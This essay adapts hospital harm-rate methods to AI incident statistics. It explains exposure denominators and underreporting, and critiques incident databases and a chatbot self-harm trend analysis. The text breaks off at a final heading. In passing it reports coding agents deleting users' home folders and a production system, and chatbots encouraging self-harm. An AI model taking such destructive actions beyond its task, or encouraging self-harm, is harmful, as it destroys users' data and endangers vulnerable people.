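# Harm per unit of exposure: patient safety rates as a model for AI accident statistics

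## What a harm rate is made of

A harm rate is a count of harms divided by the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred. Hospitals have reported the safety of their care this way for decades, such as in injuries per 100 admissions or per 1,000 days patients spend in hospital. AI has no settled equivalent. Companies, journalists and public databases report accidents in which an AI system wiped a disk or gave away private data, but a list of accidents does not show how much work similar systems did without one. Patient safety is a natural place to look for a model because its researchers have already had to argue over what to count and what to divide it by.

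The count is the numerator. The denominator is the exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred, such as the number of admissions, doses or hours. *Measures of Risk*, a training lesson for field epidemiologists, gives the general form as numerator over denominator, multiplied by a power of ten. The multiplier only makes the result easier to read. For example, hospitals write 80 harms per 1,000 days in hospital instead of 0.08 per day.

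### Harms, incidents and near misses

An adverse event is an injury that medical care caused or contributed to. A stroke is an adverse event if a blood-thinning drug made the brain bleed, but an infection that got worse despite proper treatment is not, because the illness caused the harm. The term "incident" is much broader and covers any event that somebody enters in a reporting system or database, whether or not harm followed.

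*Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009) sets out preferred terms for the World Health Organization (WHO) and explains several of them using the example of a bag of blood. If someone connects the bag to the wrong patient's line but notices before the infusion starts, the incident is a near miss, meaning that it did not reach the patient. If the blood runs in but turns out to be compatible, the incident is a no-harm incident. If the patient dies of a reaction to the blood, the incident is an adverse event.

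Definitions of these terms vary. A survey cited by Runciman and colleagues found 14 definitions of "adverse event". *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), from PSNet, the patient safety website of a US government health agency, defines a near miss as an event that caused no injury "only because of chance", so the compatible blood would presumably count as one. The word "incident" is even more confusing because AI policy often gives it a narrower meaning. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets policy standards, uses "AI incident" only for events that did actual harm and "AI hazard" for events that might have. The broader hospital meaning is safer for anyone reading a database, since an entry proves only that somebody filed a report.

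### One ward, three numbers

A hypothetical ward admits 100 patients, once each, and they stay for a total of 500 patient-days. A patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day. Thirty of the patients are harmed. Of these, 22 have one adverse event, six have two and two have three, for a total of 40 adverse events.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share harmed | 30 patients ÷ 100 admissions | 30% |
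| Event rate | 40 harms ÷ 100 admissions | 40 per 100 admissions |
| Time-based rate | 40 harms ÷ 500 patient-days × 1,000 | 80 per 1,000 patient-days |

The ward is invented but realistic. Resar's *Reflections on the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Global Trigger Tool* reports that most hospitals that search their records with this widely used tool find about 90 adverse events per 1,000 patient-days and 40 per 100 admissions, with about 30% of admissions affected.

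The three numbers describe the same patients and injuries but serve different purposes. Someone about to enter the ward wants to know the chance of being harmed at least once, which is the share harmed, 30% (epidemiologists call it the incidence proportion). A manager budgeting for the extra treatment needs the event rate, 40 harms per 100 admissions. The time-based rate measures how fast harm accumulates while patients are in the ward, which is 80 harms per 1,000 patient-days, or one for every 12.5 days of care. PSNet's *Measurement of Patient Safety* (2019) likewise notes that the choice of safety measure depends on what the measuring is for.

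One of these measures can also change while another stays the same. Suppose the ward learns to prevent every repeat injury, so that the same thirty patients are harmed but only once each. The event rate falls from 40 to 30 per 100 admissions and the time-based rate from 80 to 60 per 1,000 patient-days, but the share of admissions with harm does not change. For this reason, *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009), the manual for the record-searching method, describes the percentage of admissions with an adverse event as convenient for lay leaders but less sensitive to improvement. It recommends the rate per 1,000 patient-days for tracking harm over time.

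Some epidemiologists use the word "rate" only for measures per unit of time, while others also use it for simple proportions. *Measures of Risk* gives the example of a picnic after which 20 of 130 people fell ill. The usual name for that fraction is an "attack rate", although it is a proportion and does not involve time. This inconsistency causes little confusion as long as the reader can tell whether the numerator counts people or events. An event rate can exceed 100%, unlike a proportion of people, because the same patient can be harmed more than once, as when 100 patients suffer 150 harms.

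### Three decisions behind every rate

Calculating a harm rate requires deciding what counts as a harm, what counts as one unit of exposure, and which units were at risk. None of these decisions is obvious, even in a hospital.

The number of adverse events depends on how harm is defined. PSNet recounts two cases from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, a review of hospital records. One patient had a stroke during an examination of the heart's arteries, although the examination was justified and the doctors carried it out in the standard way. Another went to his doctor with rectal bleeding and was reassured after only a limited examination. Twenty-two months later he was found to have colon cancer that had spread to his liver. The Harvard investigators counted both as adverse events. Griffin and Resar would count the stroke, because they include harm that nobody could have prevented, but they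 leave out harm from care that staff failed to give, which most likely excludes the cancer. The glossary in WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) limits adverse events to preventable harm, which would seem to include the cancer and exclude the stroke. The same two patients therefore count as two adverse events under the Harvard definition and as one under each of the others, with a different patient counted each time.

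Definitions also differ in the kinds of harm they count. Runciman and colleagues include suffering, such as fear or grief, whereas Griffin and Resar count only physical injury. Applying a definition also takes judgment, and according to PSNet, even highly trained reviewers usually reach only moderate agreement on whether a given record contains an adverse event.

The unit of exposure has to fit the harms being counted, which is harder than counting admissions or days. Griffin and Resar include adverse events that patients already had when they arrived, such as an injury from a drug that a clinic prescribed, because they want to measure what the patient went through and not only what the hospital did. They report that fewer than 10% of the harms found are of this kind. Suppose 3 of the invented ward's 40 harms are. Those three did not arise during the ward's 500 patient-days, and without them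 the rate is 74 per 1,000 patient-days instead of 80. Including them is defensible, but the numerator then covers some care that the denominator does not.

The denominator of a harm rate should include only people who were at risk. *Measures of Risk* uses ovarian cancer as its example. Men do not belong in the denominator, and strictly speaking neither do women whose ovaries have been removed, though epidemiologists seldom have the data to exclude them. Hospitals must also decide who was at risk, but anatomy is less help there. Griffin and Resar include only the records of adults who were formally admitted and stayed at least 24 hours, and they exclude psychiatric and rehabilitation patients. Medical care can injure psychiatric patients too, but they are excluded because the method relies on a list of clues in the record, and the list has none for them. In practice, "at risk" can come to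 mean "at risk of a harm that this method would find".

Choices like these can change a rate substantially. If 20 of the ward's 100 patients went home unharmed within a few hours, excluding them from the count leaves 80 admissions. Without any change in care, the share of patients harmed rises from 30% to 37.5%, and the event rate rises from 40 to 50 per 100 admissions.

### AI agents and their records

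An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools. The tools can include a web browser, a programming environment or a bank account (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). The task is whatever a person asks for, such as fixing a fault in a program or ordering groceries. A run is one session of the agent working on one task, from start to stop. During a run, the agent repeats a loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). An action is one step by which the agent affects something outside itself. It is usually a tool call, in which the language model at the agent's core produces a request, for example to delete a folder, and the surrounding software, known as the harness, carries it out.

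One run can contain many actions. *TraceDance* (2026) reports averages of 52.4 tool calls per recorded session for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 22.2 for another agent, OpenClaw. These calls can be counted because the software can keep an activity log, which at its fullest records all the agent's inputs and outputs, with times and session identifiers. An agent's exposure should therefore be much easier to count than a hospital's, at least for whoever holds the logs, but the records can be ambiguous or incomplete. *Codified Context* (2026) counts 283 sessions with a coding agent, containing 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 turns that the agent took by itself. A "session" there means one conversation, and with about ten prompts in each, some conversations probably held several tasks and so several runs. A cache cleanup had also destroyed some of the early files. Companies delete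 logs on purpose too. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues gave Anthropic's default storage period as 30 days, so anyone who wants a denominator has to count before the logs are deleted.

### Ten out of what?

An agent can do harm without anyone intending it. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described what his team had found after "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files while working in Codex, the company's programming agent (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Most often, the model had tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, and had then deleted the home folder itself, which Sottiaux called an honest mistake.

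Counting AI accidents involves the same three decisions as counting harm in a hospital. One is whether a deletion counts as a harm if the user gets the files back. Fortune (2026) reported an accident with Claude Code, similar to the Codex one, in which the agent erased a man's production system when it should only have removed duplicates. He eventually recovered his data with outside help. Under Griffin and Resar's hospital rule, which counts temporary harm if it required intervention, this would be an accident. A company that counted only permanent losses would leave it out.

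Deciding which runs were at risk is harder. According to Sottiaux, the Codex deletions mostly happened when users had given the agent full access to the machine, with no sandbox (a barrier that limits what the agent can reach) and no automatic review of its actions. Counting runs behind a working sandbox is rather like counting men in a study of ovarian cancer, because it lowers the rate without revealing much about the danger. But since the deletions mostly, not always, happened under those conditions, a company that excluded every sandboxed run might also exclude a few real accidents.

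A harm rate also needs a unit of exposure. "A handful" is a numerator without a denominator, and an imprecise one, since it can include only the deletions that somebody noticed and reported. A more exact count would not help much by itself. Suppose an AI company announces that its agents caused ten accidents last year. If they made a thousand runs, one run in a hundred went wrong, and few people would trust such an agent with their files. If they made a hundred million runs, one in ten million went wrong. The company could just as well divide by tasks, single actions, hours of operation or users, and each would give a different rate for the same ten accidents.

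## Why a count of incidents misleads

The ten accidents in that imaginary announcement would be only the ones that the company had heard about. The number of reports that reach a company or a database depends on how much activity there was, how often it did harm, and how often somebody noticed the harm and recorded it. The reporting probability is the chance that a harm which occurred gets into the record. These quantities multiply:

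**reported count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability**

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) names the same three factors and argues that raw counts of AI incidents do not separate them. Suppose a company's agents carry out one million tasks in a year and cause 10 harms per 100,000 tasks, or 100 in total. If users report 5% of these harms, the company receives 5 reports. In the second year, the agents carry out four million tasks and the harm rate halves. The company adds a button that makes reporting easier, and users report 10% of harms.

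| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 4 million | × 4 |
| Harms per 100,000 tasks | 10 | 5 | × 0.5 |
| Harms that occurred | 100 | 200 | × 2 |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Reports | 5 | 20 | × 4 |

Reports quadrupled while the harm rate per task halved. Anyone who saw only the two counts would probably conclude that the agents had become more dangerous. The total number of harms did double, which matters to whoever pays for the repairs.

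Dividing the reports by the tasks corrects for exposure but not for changes in the probability that a harm is reported. The company received 5 reports per million tasks in both years because the harm rate halved while that probability doubled, so a published rate would show no progress.

Starting from the same first year, the 20 reports could also come from four times as many tasks, a harm rate four times as high, or users reporting 20% of harms instead of 5%, with nothing else changed in each case. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, makes this argument about AI harms in general. If the reported number doubles in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or people may be using AI twice as much. A government would want to respond differently in each case, but it can't tell from the count which case it faces.

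### How many harms go unreported

Hospitals can estimate how likely staff are to report an injury because many injuries leave traces in the patient's record even when nobody files a report. Researchers can search a sample of records for injuries and check how many the staff reported.

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared the record search that gave the invented ward its realistic numbers with two cheaper methods, using 795 patient records from October 2004 at three large US hospitals. The cheaper methods were each hospital's voluntary reporting system and a set of indicators that a computer works out from the diagnosis codes assigned at discharge. Together the three methods found 393 adverse events, of which the record search accounted for 354, the coded indicators for 35 and the voluntary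 reports for 4.

The study is best known for finding that the usual methods, voluntary reports and coded indicators together, "missed 90 percent of the adverse events". Voluntary reports alone missed 99%. Neglect probably doesn't explain this, because Classen and colleagues had picked hospitals with well-established safety programmes. The true reporting probability may have been even lower, since they regard even the record search's count as a minimum.

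Other studies give somewhat higher figures. *Characterization of Adverse Events Detected in a Large Health Care Delivery System* (Kennerly, Kudyakov and colleagues, 2014) sampled the records of adults who stayed at least three days in one of eight hospitals between 2007 and 2011. It found voluntary reports for fewer than 5% of the stays in which the hospital had harmed the patient. A systematic review, *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records*, gives a usual range of 2% to 8%, and a US government inspection of care for Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, found 14%. The studies define and search for harm differently, which probably explains part of the spread.

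When staff report so few harms, a small change in their reporting habits has a large effect on the count. If they go from reporting 5% of harms to reporting 10%, the count doubles without any change in care, and if they reported every harm, it would be twenty times as high. In a hospital where staff already reported 80% of harms, better reporting could raise the count by at most a quarter.

Some kinds of harm are also more likely to be reported than others. According to *Epidemiology of patient safety incidents in a long-term rehabilitative hospital in KwaZulu-Natal*, falls, pressure ulcers (bedsores) and drug-related events make up most voluntary reports, but only 26% of the adverse events that reviewers find in case notes. A fall is sudden and easy to recognise, whereas an infection after surgery can be mistaken for bad luck. A hospital that ranked its dangers by the number of reports would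 therefore rank them partly by how visible they are. Reports about AI agents are presumably skewed in the same way, because a user will soon notice that an agent has deleted their home folder but may never notice that it put a wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

### What a high count means in English hospitals

England has one of the largest collections of safety reports in the world. Staff, patients and members of the public can record safety events in a national system operated by NHS England, the body that runs the country's public health service. Its *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) gives a total of 829,300 events for January to March 2026, many of which injured nobody. The total includes 11,381 instances of good care, which staff can record so that others learn from them. Of the incidents graded for physical harm, 64% had done none and another 30% had done little.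 Staff graded 4,126 as fatal.

NHS England warns readers not to treat the number of recorded events as a measure of danger. It says the number has grown over the years mainly because the recording culture has improved. It also cautions that an organisation with a low recording rate may be failing to record events, while one with a high rate may be more open.

The same caution applies when the total falls. NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2025) gives 832,301 events for the same three months a year earlier, so the 2026 figure is about 0.4% lower. But staff keep adding and deleting records, and a planned revision had already moved the 2025 figure by 0.6%, more than the difference between the two years.

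A low count of incidents doesn't necessarily mean little harm. Most people see a doctor in general practice, but only 573 of England's 6,235 practices recorded any incidents in the 2026 quarter, for a total of 1,554. All 205 NHS trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and other services, took part and recorded 752,570. General practice therefore recorded about one five-hundredth as many incidents as the trusts, which is not a reasonable estimate of its relative harm.

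Dividing by activity does not make the hospitals comparable either. In the 2026 quarter, acute trusts, which run the general hospitals, recorded between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days (much the same as patient-days). Some of that fourteenfold spread may reflect real differences in safety, but much of it could come from differences in reporting. Suppose one hospital has 80 harms per 1,000 patient-days and staff report 2% of them, while another has 40 and staff report 8%. The first hospital's reported rate is 1.6 and the second's is 3.2, so the safer hospital looks twice as dangerous. In the 2025 edition, NHS England told readers not to use the rates to compare trusts directly.

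Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, tested whether reporting rates track safety. They obtained 5.9 million reports that English acute hospitals had sent to an earlier national system between 2003 and 2013. Hospitals sent about 67,000 reports from 2003 to 2005 and more than a million in a single year by 2013. The growth came as more hospitals joined and staff became more willing to report, so it does not show that the hospitals became more dangerous.

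Howell and colleagues compared hospitals using the reports from 2011. They calculated each trust's reports per 100 admissions (the median was 5.87) and correlated this rate with other measures of the trusts. These included the number of doctors and nurses per bed, patients' ratings of their care, negligence claims, and a mortality index that compares actual deaths with the number expected for the trust's mix of patients.

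Howell and colleagues found a correlation of −0.01 between trusts' reporting rates and the mortality index, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Trusts with more reports should have had more unexpected deaths if reporting rates measured danger, and fewer if they measured good safety habits. The correlation between reporting rates and patients' ratings was 0.09, which could easily have arisen by chance. The paper's abstract describes a significant link between more reports and fewer negligence claims, but its tables do not support this.

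Reporting rates were more closely related to the answers to a staff survey. Trusts whose staff felt encouraged to report had higher rates (correlation 0.26), and trusts whose staff believed the organisation punished people involved in incidents had lower rates (−0.18). The reporting rate had no significant relationship with the share of staff who said they had seen an incident in the past month, but it rose with the share who said they had reported one. These correlations are weak and leave most of the variation between trusts unexplained, but they suggest that reporting rates depend more on willingness to report than on the number of incidents.

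The lack of a link between reporting rates and mortality may mean that the rates contain almost no information about safety. It may also mean that safer hospitals have fewer harms but report a larger share of them, so the two effects cancel, as they did for the agents in the worked example. The mortality index is also a poor measure of safety. Howell and colleagues cite evidence that it is only weakly related to avoidable deaths.

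Counting only the reports of actual harm gave slightly different results. Trusts with more doctors per bed reported less harm, possibly because their care was safer. Trusts with more negligence claims reported more harm, but staff may file a report because they expect a claim. Howell and colleagues conclude that nobody should use reporting rates to assess how safe a hospital is.

### How AI incident databases collect cases

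Outsiders cannot search an AI company's logs the way reviewers search patient records, so public figures on AI accidents come mostly from the news. The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is largely automatic. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026, the first held 1,460 incidents from all years, and the second held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards that might have led to harm. Both databases draw on much the same news, so the sixfold difference in incidents probably comes largely from how they collect and sort it.

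The AI Incident Database grows when somebody submits an article, a court filing or a social media post and a human editor accepts it. Most contributors said they send in what they happen to come across in their reading. Of the 5,866 submissions so far, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named people. The count could therefore fall because a few of them lost interest, even if AI systems did as much harm as before.

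The OECD monitor takes groups of related articles from a commercial news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. It compares articles only within a four-day window, so if a newspaper reports an accident in March and the resulting lawsuit in September, the monitor may record two incidents. It also picks up articles that describe a general pattern rather than a particular event.

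These habits can change a count greatly. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The identity at the start of this section assumes that each report represents one real harm, which was not true of most of these entries.

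The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Since one entry can describe many harms, Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many harmful conversations each entry represented. The estimated total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries produced nearly all of the increase. One concerned chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm, and the other a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A single company's disclosure can add thousands of harms to the total, so the total depends partly on which companies publish such statistics.

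An AI accident has to pass six filters before it reaches such a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. The losses multiply, so if 60% of cases passed each filter, fewer than 5% would pass all six. At 67% per filter, about 9% would, so modest improvements at every step could nearly double the count.

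The filters also let some harms through more easily than others. If a chatbot shocks an English-speaking user who takes a screenshot, the incident is likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant can afford to pursue a complaint, no journalist covers the story, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

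*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME in January 2026, reported that incidents such as deepfake scams and chatbot-induced delusions had been rising steadily. The article opens by noting that AI had spread around the world over the previous year. Greater use would raise the count even if the rate of harm per use stayed constant, and so would greater interest among journalists. The rise is good evidence that people now record more AI harms, and fair evidence that more occur, but it does not show that any given use of AI has become more dangerous.

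### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this problem by estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and then comparing how fast each has grown. The analyst first specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe, then asks how many of the risk events happen in each period among the subjects that had the opportunity. For self-driving cars, the question is how many crashes with injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year. To write out the question, the analyst has to decide what counts as a harm and who was at risk before looking at the numbers.

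The analyst then estimates harm and exposure from the best available evidence, which falls into one of four tiers. Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as a register of crashes. At tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources, such as a census and a survey. At tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. If that range covers more than a factor of 100, or if the experts cannot agree, the analyst declines to give an estimate, which is tier 4. The resulting rate is only as trustworthy as the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases provide only a lower bound on the harm.

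If harm has grown faster than exposure, harm per unit of exposure has risen. Combining this trend with the trend in exposure gives one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Targeted protection |
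| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue as before |

The names can mislead. Even when the label is "Mitigating", total harm grows if exposure rises faster than the harm rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues point this out and advise reading the label alongside the underlying estimates.

Mengesha and colleagues also attach weights to the labels to show how uncertain the result is. The analyst chooses an uncertainty factor for each estimate. A factor of two means the true value is probably between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws many possible values for harm and exposure in each period and counts how often each trajectory occurs. A draw is "unclassifiable" if either trend is within about 5% of flat. Mengesha and colleagues offer no formal way to choose the factors, so the weights depend partly on the analyst's judgment.

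### The chatbot case

The main example is conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counts as a harm if the chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them. Exposure is the number of all conversations in which people seek this support, however the chatbot replies.

Nobody publishes that number, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from partial sources. They took the number of weekly ChatGPT users in the United States and scaled it up to include other chatbots. They then applied OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. To estimate harm, they multiplied each month's conversations by the share of undesired replies, which they derived from OpenAI's published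 test results for its own models. That gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell to about 55% of its earlier level. The case is classified as "Mitigating" with a weight of 58.6%, against 31.6% for "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "Escalating". Mengesha and colleagues conclude that chatbots did more harm in total but became safer per use.

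The second half of that conclusion has much less behind it than the calculation suggests. Since they computed harm as exposure times the share of undesired replies, dividing the harm by the exposure gives back that share:

**harm ÷ exposure = (conversations × undesired share) ÷ conversations = undesired share**

They put the share at 60% for every month of 2024 (2.4 million divided by 4 million). For 2025 they used 60% through July, 20% for August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year, as OpenAI brought in newer models. The simple average for 2025 is about 40%. Because use grew during the year, the later months, which had lower shares, count for more and bring the result down to 33% (4 million divided by 12 million).

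The estimates of user numbers therefore have almost no effect on the harm rate. If OpenAI had underestimated the share of users at risk by a factor of ten in both years, harm and exposure would both be ten times as large and the rate would be the same. User numbers affect only the weight each month gets. The falling rate adds no information beyond OpenAI's own report that its newer models gave fewer undesired replies.

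That report may well be accurate, but it is narrow evidence for a claim about all chatbots. OpenAI tested its own models, on conversations it described as challenging, and Mengesha and colleagues applied the results to every other company's chatbots. They acknowledge that this could hide differences between products, and single out companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with the user. If those products did not improve, their users were no safer in 2025 than before.

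The supporting evidence is not independent either. Mengesha and colleagues note that the incident databases point in the same direction as their harm estimate. But much of the 2025 increase in the AI Incident Database came from the entry about OpenAI's statement on suicidal users, so OpenAI's figures appear on both sides of the comparison. The weight of 58.6% has a related weakness, because the calculation draws harm and exposure independently, as if their errors were unrelated, although one was calculated from the other. The calculation also has no separate term for the most important uncertainty, which is whether OpenAI's test results hold for real conversations and for other chatbots.

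The self-driving car example is much stronger because the figures for harm and exposure come from different sources. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes, and its records contain 537 relevant crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles, although the count alone would make the cars seem nearly twice as dangerous.

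The mileage is still an estimate, even though Santoro calls self-driving cars the one area of AI where the denominator problem "largely does not exist". Mengesha and colleagues had to piece together the 2025 figure from an industry association's totals and two announcements by Waymo, the largest operator. They also had to guess Waymo's share of all miles, and used the average of 49% and 68%. Using one share or the other gives a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the rate falls in either case, but the size of the fall depends on the share used.

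Deliberate attacks are harder to measure, because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks often go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues label both AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and deepfake scams unclassifiable. In the annual breach statistics they used for the financial firms, confirmed breaches at large organisations fell from 117 to 50 while the sector's total rose from 927 to 1,300. They attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations contributed data.

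Comparing trends cancels out reporting bias only if the bias is stable. If people report 5% of harms in both years, the number of reports per task falls by half when the harm rate does. In English hospitals, the reporting probability almost certainly changed. AI reporting is much younger, and new databases, lawsuits and press interest are all likely to change the share of harms reported from one year to the next.

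### What reporting laws ask for

New laws could make AI incident reporting more regular, although the existing ones cover only a small part of the harm. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Under Article 73, reports about "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, go to national authorities.

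In April 2026, Santoro expected the incident-reporting rules to take effect that August. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so regular reports under it will presumably not begin before those dates.

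Two US states have passed narrower laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both apply to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both laws cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and neither requires the reports to be public. Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the EU's definition of a serious incident for leaving out many harms that most people would call serious. The deletion of a user's home folder would most likely fall outside all three laws.

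None of these reporting duties, as Mengesha and colleagues describe them, requires companies to report exposure. A company has to report that something went wrong, but not how many tasks its systems completed or how many people used them. Separate EU rules on monitoring products after release, in Article 72 of the Act and in a code of practice for general-purpose models, come closest. They require companies to collect and analyse relevant data, which could include exposure, but do not specify a method. The EU authorities also have no duty to combine the incident reports they receive or to publish them. A regulator who received the 20 reports in the worked example would therefore know only the bottom row of the table and have to ask the company for the rest.

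## Rates per admission and per patient-day

A hospital knows its exposure because it records every admission and discharge. It can divide its harms by the number of admissions or by the number of patient-days. Although both rates use the same harms, one hospital can appear safer than another by one rate and less safe by the other.

### From 3.7 to 49 harms per 100 admissions

The first large studies of medical injury measured adverse events per admission. *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy* (Sharek, 2012) gives the rates from the two most cited. The Harvard Medical Practice Study found 3.7 adverse events per 100 admissions, and a later study in Utah and Colorado found 2.9. Newer studies found far more using the Global Trigger Tool, a record search described in Griffin and Resar's manual. Sharek lists 49 per 100 admissions at three large hospitals, 36 among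 Medicare patients and 25 across North Carolina.

The thirteenfold difference between the US figures overstates any increase in danger, because the two methods count different things. In *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022) point out that the Harvard method counts only the most severe adverse event for each patient, whereas the trigger tool counts them all. The Harvard figure is therefore the share of patients harmed, though people quote it as a number of events. The comparable figure in the newer studies is the share of patients harmed, which ranged from 18% to 33%. Those shares are still five to nine times the Harvard figure, probably in large part because the Harvard method is designed to find more serious injuries.

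Even the figure of 49 depends on which adverse events it includes. It comes from the comparison by Classen and colleagues and includes every event that any of their three detection methods found. Eggenschwiler and colleagues list the same study at 44.5, which includes only the events that the record search found.

Griffin and Resar ask hospitals to report all three measures in the invented ward's table. They call the rate per 1,000 patient-days the traditional measure and describe the rate per 100 admissions as easier for hospital leaders to understand.

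For infections, at least, dividing by patient-days is a fairly recent practice. According to the epidemiologist Vandenbroucke, the US Centers for Disease Control promoted a "rate" of infected patients divided by admissions until the early 1980s, although Major Greenwood, an epidemiologist in London, had objected to that calculation in 1947. Its weakness is that a patient who stays a month counts the same as one who leaves the next day, despite having far longer to catch an infection.

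Kennerly and colleagues published all three measures for eight US hospitals: about 61 adverse events per 1,000 patient-days, 38 per 100 admissions, and harm in 32% of admissions. Their study covered 9,017 records, and none of the later US studies that Eggenschwiler and colleagues include covered as many as 500, so these are still among the best American figures.

Other studies report widely different rates. Eggenschwiler and colleagues combined 54 studies from 26 countries that used the trigger tool or a close variant. The pooled average was 30 adverse events per 100 admissions, but individual results ranged from 2.5 to 140. They calculate that a new study could plausibly find anywhere from about 5 to 165, so the average is a poor benchmark.

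Some of this spread is unrelated to safety. Studies with experienced reviewers found 40.9 adverse events per 100 admissions, while those with inexperienced reviewers found 12.4. Studies in which the patients' average age was above 70 found 63.7, while those with younger groups found 25.9. Eggenschwiler and colleagues could examine such factors only one at a time, so part of each difference may be due to another factor.

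They also argue that researchers should use patients' time as the denominator, because it makes studies easier to compare. In their own data, dividing by days seems to remove some of the disagreement between studies, but most of it remains. Among studies that reported both rates, the highest rate per admission is 18 times the lowest, and the highest rate per patient-day is 11 times the lowest. Across all the studies, the highest rate per 100 admissions is 56 times the lowest, compared with 11 times per 1,000 patient-days (139.6 against 12.4), but most of the lowest figures per admission come from a single study of eight countries that did not report patient-days.

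### Converting one rate into the other

The two rates differ only by the average length of stay:

**harms ÷ admissions = (harms ÷ patient-days) × (patient-days ÷ admissions)**

The last term is the mean stay in days. Since hospitals multiply one rate by 100 and the other by 1,000, a factor of ten is left over:

**events per 100 admissions = events per 1,000 patient-days × mean stay in days ÷ 10**

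The invented ward had 80 harms per 1,000 patient-days and a mean stay of 5 days, which gives 40 harms per 100 admissions, as before. The formula also works on real data. *Adverse events in orthopedic care identified via the Global Trigger Tool* (Rutberg, Borgstedt-Risberg and colleagues, 2016) reports 27.0 harms per 1,000 patient-days in Swedish orthopaedic care and a mean stay of 7.0 days. The formula gives 18.9 harms per 100 admissions, and rounding could explain the difference from the reported 19.0.

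The same formula gives the mean stay when a study reports both rates but not the stay itself, and the mean stay often explains a puzzling result. A US study of 17,295 admissions, also in the review, found 38 harms per 100 admissions, the same as Kennerly and colleagues, but 85 per 1,000 patient-days compared with their 61. These rates imply a mean stay of 4.5 days in the larger study and 6.2 days in theirs. Kennerly and colleagues included only patients who stayed at least three days, which raises the average. The gap between 85 and 61 may therefore reflect which patients were sampled rather than how safe their care was.

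In a more extreme pair from the review, a Chinese study found 127 harms per 100 admissions and a US study found 21.1, so admission to the Chinese hospital looks six times as dangerous. Per 1,000 patient-days, the Chinese rate is 22.4 and the US rate 68.9, so a day there looks about a third as dangerous. These rates imply a mean stay of 57 days in the Chinese study and 3 days in the US study. The Chinese patients were over 70 on average, but eight weeks is still a very long stay for an acute hospital, and one of the published figures may be wrong. The formula is therefore also useful for spotting possible errors in published rates.

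### Three hospitals in Mexico

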